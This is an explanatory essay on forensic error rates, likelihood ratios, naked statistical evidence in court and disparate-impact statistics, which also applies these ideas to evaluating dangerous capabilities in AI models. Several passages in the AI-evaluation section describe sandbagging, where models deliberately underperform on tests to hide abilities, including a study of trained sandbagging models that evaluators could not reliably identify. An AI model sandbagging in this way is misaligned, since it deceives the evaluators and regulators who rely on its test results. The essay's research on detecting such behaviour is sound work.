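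The best-known example is a 2011 study of fingerprint examiners by Bradford Ulery and colleagues, which the FBI helped to run. In the study, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. One print in each pair resembled those found at crime scenes, and the other was a clear print from a known person. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. To make the non-matching pairs difficult, they searched an FBI database for similar-looking prints from different people.

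Among prints that examiners considered clear enough to identify someone, they wrongly matched 6 of 4,083 pairs from different people, a false positive rate of about 0.1 percent. They wrongly excluded 450 of 5,969 pairs from the same person, a false negative rate of 7.5 percent. Five examiners made all the false matches, while 85 percent made at least one false exclusion. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* summarises a later study of palm prints that found a similar imbalance, with a false positive rate of 0.7 percent and a false negative rate of 9.5 percent. Examiners seem to require strong evidence before declaring a match, much as a criminal court does before convicting.

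A single round of answers also doesn't show whether examiners would make the same decisions again. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 of the examiners on 25 pairs that each had judged about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89.1 percent of their matches and 90.1 percent of their exclusions. Most of the changed answers became "inconclusive", so few examiners reversed themselves outright.

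PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as valid in principle. Temple Law's *POTUS, PCAST and Forensics* quotes PCAST's warning that the false positive rate was "substantial" and probably higher than many jurors expected. The 2011 study found six errors among 3,628 definite answers, or about 1 in 600, but PCAST's upper confidence limit meant the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 306. A smaller study by a Florida police laboratory gave an upper limit of 1 in 18, though many of its errors may have been clerical.

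PCAST was more critical of firearms examination, in which examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether a particular gun fired them. Forensic Resources quotes PCAST's conclusion that the field fell short because validity requires at least two suitable studies and only one existed. That study estimated a false positive rate of 1 in 66, with an upper limit of 1 in 46.

Prosecutors objected that these figures overstate the errors that reach a courtroom. Kaminar points out that the studies left out the procedures accredited laboratories use to catch an individual's mistakes. If a second examiner checked each firearms match without knowing the first answer, and the two made errors independently, the error rate would fall from 1.5 percent to about 0.02 percent. In the 2011 fingerprint study, no two examiners made the same false match. But experts are more likely to err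 on a pair that another expert got wrong, and a checker who knows the first answer may agree with it. Examiners in these studies also knew they were being tested, which may have made them more careful than usual. It would be sounder to measure the error rate of the whole procedure, including the second examiner's check.

Error rates also depend on how difficult the samples are. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, found that document examiners attributed writing to the wrong person in 3.1 percent of comparisons between different writers. The rate was 8.7 percent when the two writers were twins and 2.5 percent when they were not. The average therefore understates the risk of error for a defendant whose twin is also a suspect.

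### How to count "inconclusive"

Examiners may also call a comparison inconclusive, and the error rate can change greatly depending on how researchers count these answers. The firearms study that PCAST relied on, by David Baldwin and colleagues at the Ames Laboratory in 2014, included 2,178 usable comparisons between different guns. Examiners correctly excluded 1,421, wrongly matched 22 and called 735 inconclusive. The table shows the error rates for this study and the 2011 fingerprint study under three ways of counting.

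| Error | Inconclusive counts as correct | Inconclusive left out | Inconclusive counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching different people's fingerprints | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11% |
| Excluding the same person's fingerprints | 7.5% | 11% | 39% |
| Matching cartridge cases from different guns | 1.0% | 1.5% | 35% |

Leaving inconclusive answers out of the error rate shows how often a definite answer is wrong. Counting them as wrong shows how often the method fails to give the right answer, but it treats an examiner who admits that a smudged print is unusable the same as one who accuses the wrong person. Counting them as correct would let an examiner achieve a perfect score by never reaching a conclusion.

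The psychologist Jeff Kukucka accused the handwriting researchers of treating inconclusive answers as correct. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) responded in *Reply to Kukucka* that they counted such answers neither as errors nor as successes, and had published rates calculated in several ways. Keeping inconclusive answers in the total lowers the error rate exactly as much as counting them as correct would, but readers who have all the counts can calculate whichever rate they need.

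Later firearms studies have not settled the matter. Keith Monson and colleagues at the FBI reported in 2023 that 173 examiners made false matches in about 0.7 percent of bullet comparisons and 0.9 percent of cartridge case comparisons, counting inconclusive answers in the total. Also in 2023, Max Guyll and colleagues reported testing 228 examiners on cartridge cases. When examiners gave a definite answer about cases from different guns, they were right more than 99 percent of the time. With inconclusive answers included, they correctly excluded only 63.5 percent of those pairs. They were about six times as likely to answer "inconclusive" when the cases came from different guns as when they came from the same gun.

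### From error rates to a probability

The likelihood ratio avoids the dispute by treating "inconclusive" as a separate result. It is the probability of a result if a claim is true divided by the probability of that result if the claim is false. In the Ames study, examiners matched 1,075 of 1,090 pairs from the same gun, or 98.6 percent, and 22 of the 2,178 pairs from different guns, or 1.01 percent. The likelihood ratio for a match is 98.6/1.01, so a match is about 98 times as likely if the same gun fired both cartridges as if different guns did.

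Examiners answered "inconclusive" for only 11 of the same-gun pairs, about 1 percent, compared with 34 percent of the different-gun pairs. That answer was therefore about 33 times as likely when the guns were different. A jury that treats "inconclusive" as neutral may be ignoring evidence that favours the defendant. The ratio will vary between laboratories, because some do not let examiners exclude a gun of the same make and model.

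To get the probability that the guns are the same, a factfinder also needs a starting probability based on the other evidence. The calculation uses odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose that witnesses and motive make it 50 percent likely that the suspect's gun was used. The odds are 1 to 1 before the test and 98 to 1 after a match, a probability of 99 percent. Now suppose that police have no suspect and test 1,000 seized guns, one of which they know fired the cartridge. For any one gun, the odds are 1 to 999 before the test and 98 to 999 after a match, a probability of about 9 percent. The examiner would probably match the right gun and about ten wrong ones.

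The examiner's error rates are the same in both cases, but the probability after the first match exceeds the 91 percent standard that corresponds to Blackstone's ratio, while the probability after the second falls far short even of a preponderance. A match raises the probability to 91 percent only if the other evidence already puts it at about 9 percent or more. A judge can reasonably admit both results, because both greatly change the odds. Whether such a probability can ever support a verdict without other evidence is a separate legal question.

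### Whether judges look at error rates

Judges often cannot do this calculation because the error rates are unknown. *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* states that there are not enough data to estimate the accuracy of most forensic methods that US courts have admitted. Even fingerprint research has focused partly on other topics, such as how to lift prints and search databases. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* distinguishes these topics from the validity of the examiner's decision.

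Judges may also misunderstand the rates they are given. In a survey of 400 state trial judges published in 2001, Sophia Gatowski and colleagues found that only 4 percent clearly understood what an error rate was. In a study of 208 federal trial court opinions published in 2014, John Meixner and Shari Diamond found that judges seldom analysed a numerical error rate but more often examined flaws in an expert's method that could lead to mistakes. Meixner and Diamond consider this an implicit form of the same inquiry. Looking for such flaws may detect a careless expert, but it cannot show whether a method errs once in 20 cases or once in 2,000.

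Meanwhile, experts have continued to claim more than their methods support. Capra found that forensic experts had overstated their findings in about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases, and notes that most courts kept to their precedents despite PCAST's report. One exception is *Abruquah v. State* (2023), in which Maryland's highest court reviewed the firearms studies, including their inconclusive answers, and ruled 4–3 that an examiner should not have testified without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's gun. The most practical use of an error rate may be to limit what an expert can say, since excluding a fallible but informative test also causes errors.

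### The error rate of a dangerous-capability evaluation

The same questions would arise if the government sued an AI developer in federal court over a test score, because the government's expert would have to satisfy Rule 702. An agency deciding whether to license the developer's model would not have to apply that rule.

A tester can calculate how much a score is likely to vary by chance, but *Daubert*'s error rate is broader. A judge would want to know how often the evaluation is wrong about whether a model has a dangerous ability. To measure that, the tester needs models whose true ability is already known.

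Testers can estimate how often grading software makes mistakes by having experts grade a sample of the same answers. Suppose the software rejects 10 percent of correct answers and accepts 4 percent of wrong ones. A model with a true success rate of 50 percent will then score 47 percent on average (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.04). A tester who knows both rates can therefore compare the score with 47 percent instead of 50. This corrects for grading errors, but not for tasks that fail to represent the danger or a model that performs below its ability.

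Researchers can create test cases with known answers by training the models themselves. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025) describes a contest in which one team trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Training a model on a correct example of the task consistently brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, which made them look as if they had been underperforming deliberately. The design resembles a black-box study of fingerprint examiners, with models of known origin in place of prints.

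Five models are too few to establish an error rate. Even if the second team had classified all five correctly, the true error rate could have been as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show with the same confidence that an evaluation misses fewer than 5 percent of dangerous models, testers would need to catch 59 out of 59. Developers have not released 59 unrelated frontier models, and 59 variants of one model would probably share the same weaknesses. Models trained to hide an ability may also behave differently from one that learned to hide it on its own.

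For some dangers, a test's results have to be checked against what people can do with the model's help. In 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus. About 5.2 percent of those with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet. So few people succeeded in either group that a doubling of the success rate would probably have gone undetected. Trials like this could show whether cheaper tests predict real danger, but they are so slow that developers will have released newer models before the results appear.

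Until better studies exist, courts should probably treat a finding that a model can do a dangerous task differently from a finding that it can't. If a model completes a realistic dangerous task and an expert confirms the result, the model can do it, though it may not succeed often and the task may not resemble real misuse. If the model fails, the tester may have used poor prompts or too small a budget. Later testing can expose an ability that an evaluation missed, but nobody knows how many such abilities remain undiscovered. A developer who must prove that a model is safe therefore has to rely on a finding that it can't do something, and the error rate of that finding is harder to measure.

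## Deciding whether a statistical result is enough by itself

A party can get a test admitted, show that the probability in its favour exceeds the standard of proof, and still lose. Many lawyers and philosophers think that courts should not hold anyone liable on naked statistical evidence alone, meaning evidence that gives only how often something occurs in a group the case belongs to. If they are right, a standard of proof requires more than a high enough probability, and Kaplan's formula is incomplete.

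### Gatecrashers, prisoners and buses

The debate centres on three imaginary cases described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021). In one, devised by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen in 1977, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. Nobody issued tickets, and no witness can identify who paid. If the organisers sue a spectator, the probability that this person did not pay is 50.1 percent, which just meets the preponderance standard.

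In a case that the legal scholar Charles Nesson devised in 1979, all but one of the prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and nobody knows which one took no part. Most retellings have 100 prisoners, so each is 99 percent likely to be guilty. Shaviro's *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* puts the risk of error in Nesson's case at 4 percent, which would fit a yard of 25 prisoners.

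In the third case, which Laurence Tribe discussed in 1971, a bus hits a colour-blind woman. The Blue Bus company owns 80 percent of the buses in town and Red Bus owns the rest, so the probability that Blue Bus is responsible is 80 percent.

The table shows how many verdicts would be wrong if courts treated all such defendants alike. For the buses, it assumes 100 similar accidents and a suit against Blue Bus after each one.

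| Case | Probability of liability | Wrong verdicts if the defendant always loses | Wrong verdicts if the defendant always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rodeo spectators | 50.1% | 499 | 501 |
| 100 prisoners | 99% | 1 | 99 |
| 100 bus accidents | 80% | 20 | 80 |

Refusing to rely on the statistics produces more errors in every row. Suppose one of the 100 prisoners is innocent. Even if convicting an innocent prisoner is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, convicting all 100 does 10 units of harm and acquitting them all does 99. Most people who consider these cases would still refuse to convict on the statistics alone.

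The bus case is based on a real one, *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc*, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided in 1945. At about 1 a.m. one day in 1941, a bus in Winthrop forced a driver to swerve into a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". Rapid Transit had the only franchise for a bus line on that street, and its timetable scheduled a bus to start a half-hour trip along the route at 12:45. The trial judge directed a verdict for the company, and the higher court agreed, because a private or chartered bus could have been using the street. The court said it was "not enough that mathematically the chances somewhat favor a proposition", and that the factfinder needed an "actual belief in its truth".

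The opinion does not mention 80 percent or any other figure. Nobody had counted the other buses that used the street, so the plaintiff's evidence was weaker than in the imaginary version. She failed to meet the burden of production, and the jury never weighed her claim.

### How mock jurors respond

The psychologist Gary Wells tested the bus case in experiments published in 1992. Participants read that a bus had killed a colour-blind woman's dog on a road used only by the Blue Bus and Grey Bus companies. In one version, Blue Bus accounted for 80 percent of the bus traffic. In another, tyre tracks on the dog matched eight of the ten Blue Bus buses an investigator checked and two of the ten Grey Bus buses. In a third, the attendant at a weigh station ten minutes' drive away had logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident, but his records of bus colours were right only 80 percent of the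 time.

Participants gave similar probabilities whichever kind of evidence they read. Tripp (2010) reports in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* that almost everyone given statistics put the probability well above the civil standard, but only a few found the company liable. Those who read about the attendant were far more likely to find it liable.

The tyre tracks make this hard to justify. A randomly chosen blue bus would leave matching tracks 80 percent of the time and a grey one 20 percent of the time. The attendant would write "blue bus" 80 percent of the time if the bus was blue and 20 percent of the time if it was grey. The likelihood ratio is four in both versions, so a statistician would treat the evidence as equally strong.

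Wells suggested that jurors want evidence they would have to disbelieve if the defendant were innocent. Jurors who think a grey bus hit the dog can still accept the traffic figures, but they must conclude that the attendant made a mistake or logged a different bus. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, repeated the experiment and found evidence against this theory. Their participants were as willing to accept a computer program's conclusion as a human witness's, so a preference for human testimony does not explain the result either. The best-supported explanation was that jurors refuse to find a company liable when they can easily imagine the other company's bus hitting the dog, but this accounted for only part of the difference.

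Later studies confirmed the gap between probability and verdict. *Disjunction Between Probability and Verdict in Juror Decision Making* (Arkes, Shoots-Reinhard and Mayes, 2012) reproduced it in the first of five experiments. In another, adding a witness whose testimony had no value as evidence changed the verdicts but not the estimated probability. *Seeing is Believing* (Zamir, Ritov and Teichman, 2014) reported four experiments that controlled for the probability people assigned and for whether the evidence was statistical. People were still reluctant to impose liability based on indirect evidence, so the reluctance may extend beyond statistics to inference in general.

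Explaining the standard of proof does not seem to remove the reluctance to rely on statistics alone. In *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions*, McKinlay (2017) told some of 67 law students that "more probable than not" means 51 percent, and concluded that probabilistic evidence "still defies correct liability assignment". These experiments show that the reluctance is common, but they do not show that it is justified, and it is surely a mistake for a verdict to depend on a witness whose testimony has no evidential value.

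### Attempts to justify the refusal

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that proof requires an appropriate causal link between the evidence and the event. A witness reports a blue bus because a blue bus was there, whereas Blue Bus would have the same share of the traffic whichever company's bus caused the accident. This explains why a fallible witness can seem better than a strong statistic. But mock jurors still rejected the tyre tracks, even though the tracks came from the accident. DNA is also difficult for this view. Blood at a crime scene came from someone, but *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes* (Allen and Smiciklas, 2022) points out that the rarity of the genetic profile in the population links it to the defendant.

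David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test in 2012, based on whether evidence is sensitive to the truth. Evidence is sensitive if a factfinder would probably not have believed the claim had it been false. If the bus had been red, a good witness would probably not have called it blue, but the market shares would have been the same. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher think courts should value sensitivity for its effect on incentives, not for its own sake. A rodeo spectator whom the court will hold liable whether or not he paid gains nothing by paying. In Kaplow's terms, the verdict adds as much to the expected sanction for harmless conduct as for harmful conduct.

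This is a good reason not to expect much deterrence from such verdicts, but refusing liability does no better. If the organisers can never win, a spectator who sneaks in pays nothing and still has no incentive to buy a ticket. In the bus case, making Blue Bus pay for every unidentified accident at least gives it a reason to prevent its own, whereas neither company has such a reason under a rule of no liability. But Blue Bus then also pays for Red Bus's accidents, which penalises it for being large.

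Under the theory of normic support, which the philosopher Martin Smith applied to legal proof in 2018, whether evidence supports a claim depends on what would need explaining if the claim were false. If a witness reports a blue bus but the bus was red, something must have gone wrong, such as bad light or a lie. If 80 percent of buses are blue and a red one caused the accident, nothing needs explaining, because red buses sometimes have accidents. The theory captures the difference between a mistake and bad luck, but a coincidental DNA match is also bad luck, even at odds of one in 100 million. Smith therefore treats a conviction that rests only on such a match like one based on naked statistics, and accepts that the theory may require changes to legal practice. The theory also favours a witness who is right 70 percent of the time over a statistic that is right 99 percent of the time, which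 is hard to defend to the people who suffer the extra errors.

Sarah Moss and Georgi Gardiner focus on alternatives that the evidence has not excluded. For Gardiner, proof must rule out every relevant way the claim could be false, even an improbable one. The chance that this prisoner is the one who took no part is relevant, and the 99 percent figure does not exclude it. Moss argues that a verdict requires knowledge, which can include knowledge of a probability. In a civil case, jurors must know that the defendant is probably liable, and they don't know this if they have not ruled out a relevant alternative. Both views fit the way lawyers test a case, by asking whether anyone checked an alibi or another suspect. But it is hard to decide which alternatives are relevant. If one innocent prisoner in 100 counts but one coincidental match in 100 million does not, relevance seems to depend on probability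 after all. If it depends on something else, the theory needs to specify what, without simply repeating the intuition it is meant to explain.

Adams instead argues on moral grounds that, because a trial puts the defendant's interests at risk, the state must guard against wrongfully harming those interests across a range of ways things might have gone. This argument fits criminal punishment well but is less persuasive in a civil suit, where refusing to impose liability leaves an injured plaintiff to bear the loss.

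### Choosing the reference class

Any statistic applied to an individual also depends on the group chosen, which philosophers call the reference class. If 3 percent of smokers and 0.1 percent of people who exercise regularly have lung cancer, neither figure gives the risk for a smoker who exercises regularly. A rodeo spectator might likewise belong to a group that nearly always pays, such as season-ticket holders.

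This question arose when Charles Shonubi was sentenced for smuggling heroin. Officers had arrested him at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.4 grams in his digestive tract. He had made seven earlier trips between the United States and Nigeria, and a longer sentence depended on how much he had carried on those. The prosecution's expert used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport to calculate a 99 percent chance that Shonubi had carried at least 2,090.2 grams on the earlier trips. But Shonubi was also a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, and an estimate based on data about toll collectors would have been close to zero. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, accepted statistical evidence of this kind, but an appeals court overturned the sentence in 1997 because it wanted evidence specific to Shonubi.

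Someone caught with 103 balloons of heroin resembles other couriers much more than other toll collectors for this purpose, so the comparison with toll collectors is a fairly weak objection. A better objection is that the 99 percent figure assumed Shonubi had carried drugs on every earlier trip. The data could not test that assumption, because they came from couriers who were caught, each on a single trip.

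Critics of the objection also note that every kind of evidence has this problem. For example, a nervous witness who gives a detailed description belongs to two groups with different records of accuracy. They are right, but some groups are still better choices than others. An expert can calculate the result for several plausible groups and report the range. The choice of group matters only if some of those results meet the legal standard and others do not, and in that case the statistic cannot settle the case.

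### Defences of relying on statistics

Some writers think it is wrong to refuse to base a verdict on statistics alone. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that statistics should be sufficient on their own for a criminal conviction or a civil verdict. Nesson fears that the public would see such verdicts as bets, but *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* (2015) replies that all evidence is probabilistic. Shaviro suggests that the prisoner case may trouble people because the risk of error is obvious, while a conviction based on an eyewitness carries a risk that nobody has calculated. Ross argues more narrowly that justice can require courts to rely on bare statistics in civil cases, a position he calls "heretical" among philosophers.

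Others keep the probability standard but deny that the evidence meets it. In 1979 David Kaye argued that when a plaintiff offers nothing but a statistic, the factfinder should wonder why. The driver in *Smith* might have questioned the company's drivers or asked who had chartered buses that night. If she could have produced better evidence but didn't, perhaps it would have hurt her case, so the probability of her claim should fall. Dale Nance, another evidence scholar, argues that a verdict needs a reasonably complete body of evidence as well as a sufficient probability.

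This is the most useful reply for real disputes, because it gives parties a reason to investigate. It works less well for the rodeo and prison yard examples, which stipulate that no other evidence exists. *Reconciling Bayesian Epistemology and Narration-based Approaches to Judiciary Fact-finding* (2017) objects that saying a factfinder's belief need not match the statistic only restates what needs explaining. Allen and Smiciklas think the examples are too strange to reveal much about legal systems. A court would seldom know that exactly 499 people paid without knowing anything else about the case.

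### What courts accept

Allen and Smiciklas also argue that US law has no general aversion to statistics, and that courts will base a verdict even on naked statistics if they are reliable. DNA cases provide the clearest support. In a "cold hit", police find a suspect by searching a DNA database, and there may be little other evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some US appeals courts have upheld convictions based on such matches alone. One Missouri judge thought a match sufficient if the chance that someone else left the DNA was one in a quintillion and the DNA's location and quantity ruled out casual contact.

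Weaker matches require more care. Suppose one person in 100 million has a certain profile, and 5 million people could equally well have left the DNA. Someone who matches is then about 95 percent likely to be the source. If 50 million people could have left it, the probability falls to 67 percent. Neither calculation includes the chance that a laboratory mixed up its samples, which is far greater than one in a quintillion.

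Pawitan (2021) observes in *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* that statisticians also disagree about how to measure the strength of a match. If police search a million profiles and none belongs to the source, the chance of at least one false match is about 1 in 100. Like alpha, this is an error rate, not the probability that the matching person is innocent.

Courts accept samples more readily when they come from the defendant's own operations. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), workers at an Iowa pork plant sought overtime pay for putting on and taking off protective gear. The company had not recorded that time, so an expert analysed 744 videotaped observations and estimated averages of 18 minutes a day in two departments and 21.25 in a third. Another expert added these averages to each worker's recorded hours. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict of about $2.9 million for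 a class of more than 3,000 workers. The Court's test was whether each worker could have relied on the same study in an individual suit. It distinguished its 2011 decision against female Wal-Mart employees, who had worked in different stores under different managers.

The US government uses a similar method to recover overpayments from doctors and hospitals under Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. Suppose an auditor examines 100 random claims out of 10,000 and finds an average overpayment of $40, with a standard error of $10. The best estimate of the total overpayment is $400,000. Auditors usually demand the lower limit of a one-sided 90 percent confidence interval, which here is about $272,000. If the method works as intended, they will demand more than the provider owes in no more than about one audit in ten. The provider can challenge the sample or the auditor's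 findings on individual claims.

These methods allocate errors differently from the verdicts in the rodeo case. Paying everyone for an average of 18 minutes overpays quick workers and underpays slow ones, but the company pays about the right total. If the rodeo organisers sued everyone, they would collect 1,000 admission fees when people owed them only 501, and 499 people would pay twice. Statistics can give a fair total when one defendant is responsible for many claims, but they work much worse when each of many defendants must pay everything or nothing.

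Courts can sometimes avoid this by dividing the damages. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman developed cancer after her mother had taken a drug during pregnancy, but she could not identify which company had made the drug. California's highest court allowed her to recover from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. If Blue Bus paid 80 percent of the damages in each of 100 similar accidents, its total payments would roughly equal the harm it had caused.

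The disputed rule that a doubled risk proves causation has no such adjustment. Suppose that 10 in 10,000 people normally develop a disease, but 25 in 10,000 do after exposure to a chemical. About 15 of the 25 cases are extra, so there is a 60 percent chance that the chemical caused any one exposed patient's illness. If the relative risk is R, this chance is (R − 1)/R, which exceeds 50 percent only when R is above 2. When *Daubert* returned to the appeals court, the court required the families to show that Bendectin more than doubled the risk of birth defects. Under a strict version of this rule, all 25 patients would win. If only 18 in 10,000 exposed people developed the disease, none of the 18 would win, although the chemical had made about 8 of them ill.

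The formula can also be wrong. If a chemical brings a disease forward by ten years in people who would have developed it anyway, the number who ever get it does not change. The lifetime relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, even though the chemical harmed every patient. *Causality and Association* (2007) warns that a raised relative risk may not establish causation in the legal sense. Some courts therefore treat a doubled risk as a guide and accept a smaller increase if evidence about the particular patient makes other causes unlikely. That approach seems better, because a patient with no other risk factors does not belong in the same group as one who has several.

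### Test scores and statistics about similar models

An AI model's own test results are much closer to the Medicare audit than to the bus case. The tester uses the model's results on a sample of tasks to estimate how the same model would perform on the rest. In the earlier example, a model scored 53 percent on 200 tasks, which meant about an 80 percent chance that its score across all the tasks would exceed the 50 percent limit. The probability is the same as in the bus case, but this evidence depends on what the model itself did, and the score would fall if the developer removed the dangerous ability.

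Suppose that nobody has tested the model, but 80 of 100 earlier models trained with a similar amount of computing power exceeded the limit. The probability is again 80 percent, but it depends on the reference class. If the developer removed dangerous material from the training data, and only 5 of the 20 earlier models trained that way exceeded the limit, the narrower group gives 25 percent. If the model also uses a new training method, there may be no data on models that share both features. Computing power contributes to a model's ability, so it is better evidence than a bus company's market share, but it cannot show whether the developer's precautions worked.

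Results from related models fall between these two kinds of evidence. When a developer slightly modifies a model, a test of the original may be highly informative about the new version, but a test of a competitor's model of similar size is less informative. The tester should have to explain why the two models are alike in the respect that matters, as the workers in *Tyson* had to show that they did similar jobs.

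The theories give different results for some test scores. If a model's true rate is 49 percent and it scores 53 by chance, the error is not unusual, so Smith's theory would give little support to a finding based on that score. The same would be true of any measurement close to a limit, including a radar reading, which makes the theory a poor guide for regulators. Sensitivity is more useful here because a model that lacks an ability will seldom complete a realistic set of tasks that require it, unless the answers were in its training data. But a model that hides its ability would also get a low score, so a low score is sensitive to the truth only if the tester has good reason to think that the model performed as well as it could.

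Statistics about similar models can still help a tester interpret a result. In the earlier calculation, knowing that past models averaged around 40 percent raised the preponderance cut-off on 200 tasks only from 50.0 to 51.3. These statistics matter less as the model's own results accumulate. A regulator can therefore use computing power to decide which models to test first, without treating it as proof that any of them is dangerous.

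### Whether the objection applies to licensing

Much of the unease about naked statistics concerns blame. A court that convicts a prisoner declares that this person killed the guard, so a prisoner who is innocent suffers undeserved condemnation as well as a sentence. An authority that refuses a licence makes no such declaration. Legislators can bar 12-year-olds from driving on public roads because of the risks typical of their age, without accusing a careful 12-year-old of anything.

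The objection about incentives does apply here. If an agency refused every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a developer would have a reason to use less, but no reason to make a large model safer. The rule would also block harmless models, and a refusal can be very expensive even if nobody is to blame.

A licensing agency can reduce both problems by letting the developer rebut the statistic by testing its own model. The prisoner who took no part cannot prove it, but a developer can usually run more tests. A group statistic could then justify withholding permission until the results arrive, provided that the developer has access to a suitable test and the agency must consider the results. Fining the developer for releasing a dangerous model is closer to the prisoner's case because it punishes a past act, so the government should have to produce evidence about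 the model itself.

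## Working through a complete case: the four-fifths rule in employment discrimination

US employment law combines a numerical threshold, a significance test and a shifting burden in one kind of lawsuit. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court extended the ban to neutral practices that disadvantage a group, even if the employer intended no discrimination. Lawyers call this kind of harm "disparate impact". Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black applicants more often than white ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well.

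### Three stages

A disparate impact suit can have three stages, all under a preponderance standard. The worker must first prove that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by proving that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less impact on the group. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the worker loses at the first and third stages and the employer loses at the second.

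The second stage worked differently before 1991. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other employees were white. The Supreme Court held that the workers could not rely on these figures unless they identified the practice responsible for them. It also held that the employer had only to produce evidence of a business justification, while the burden of persuasion stayed with the workers. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) recounts how Congress overrode the second holding but kept the first in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. This opinion, by the office that advises the US government on the law (the Office of Legal Counsel), is also the main recent attack on this kind of liability. Under the act, the employer must "demonstrate" its justification, which means meeting the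 burdens of both production and persuasion.

Suppose a warehouse requires applicants to pass a mathematics test, and nobody has studied whether the scores predict good work. Under *Wards Cove*, a manager's plausible explanation might have met the burden of production, and workers without a study of their own would probably have lost. Under the 1991 act, the employer risks losing if that explanation is all it has. As in agency cases, moving the burden therefore mainly moved the cost of finding out whether the test works, here to the employer, which chose the test and holds the personnel records.

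A small employer is hard to sue successfully at the first stage but may find it hard to defend its test at the second. At that stage, according to Judge Kayatta in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), employers have to show that a test's results are "predictive of or significantly correlated with" an important part of the job. A correlation of 0.25 between test scores and performance ratings is statistically significant with 100 employees but not with 30.

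### Two ways to measure a disparity

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines' four-fifths rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80 percent of the highest rate for any group. If an employer hires 20 percent of white applicants and 14 percent of black applicants, the ratio is 0.70, so agencies would generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact.

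Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 might not count as evidence of adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. A ratio above 0.80 might count if the difference is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", but the guidelines do not specify how large a practical difference must be.

Courts took their other measure from two Supreme Court decisions of 1977. In *Castaneda v. Partida*, a Texas county had summoned 870 people for grand jury service, of whom 339 were Mexican American. Random selection from the county's population would have produced about 688 Mexican Americans. The shortfall was about 29 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly how far chance alone typically moves a result. The Court observed that a difference of more than "two or three" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was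 random. Two standard deviations correspond to a p-value of about 5 percent and three to about 0.3 percent, so the Court's phrase is consistent with very different values of alpha.

In *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, the Supreme Court used standard deviations to assess hiring by a school district near St. Louis accused of intentional discrimination. Of the 405 teachers the district had recently hired, 15 were black. If the comparison area excluded the city of St. Louis, 5.7 percent of qualified teachers were black, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. If it included the city, the figure was 15.4 percent, and the shortfall was more than six. The choice of comparison group therefore affected the result far more than whether the threshold was two or three standard deviations.

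### Two employers and opposite results

To compare two selection rates, p₁ and p₂, for groups of n₁ and n₂ applicants, a statistician calculates:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the selection rate for both groups combined, and z is the difference between the two groups' selection rates, measured in standard deviations. Courts usually look for a z of at least 1.96, which corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent significance level.

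Suppose one employer selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women. The overall selection rate is 34 percent and the standard error of the gap is 6.7 percentage points, so the 12-point gap gives a z-score of about 1.8. A much larger employer selects 50 percent of 5,000 men and 47 percent of 5,000 women. The standard error is now only 1 point, so a 3-point gap gives a z-score of about 3.0.

| | Small employer | Large employer |
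|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 40 of 100 | 2,500 of 5,000 |
| Women selected | 28 of 100 | 2,350 of 5,000 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| z | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Four-fifths rule | Disparity | No disparity |
| Significance test | No disparity | Disparity |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.47 to 1.04 | 0.90 to 0.98 |

The last row explains the conflict. The small employer's practice may be severely lopsided or harmless, and 200 applicants are too few to tell. The large employer's practice almost certainly disadvantages women, but only slightly. The four-fifths rule measures the size of the gap without accounting for uncertainty, while the significance test checks only whether chance could explain a gap of any size.

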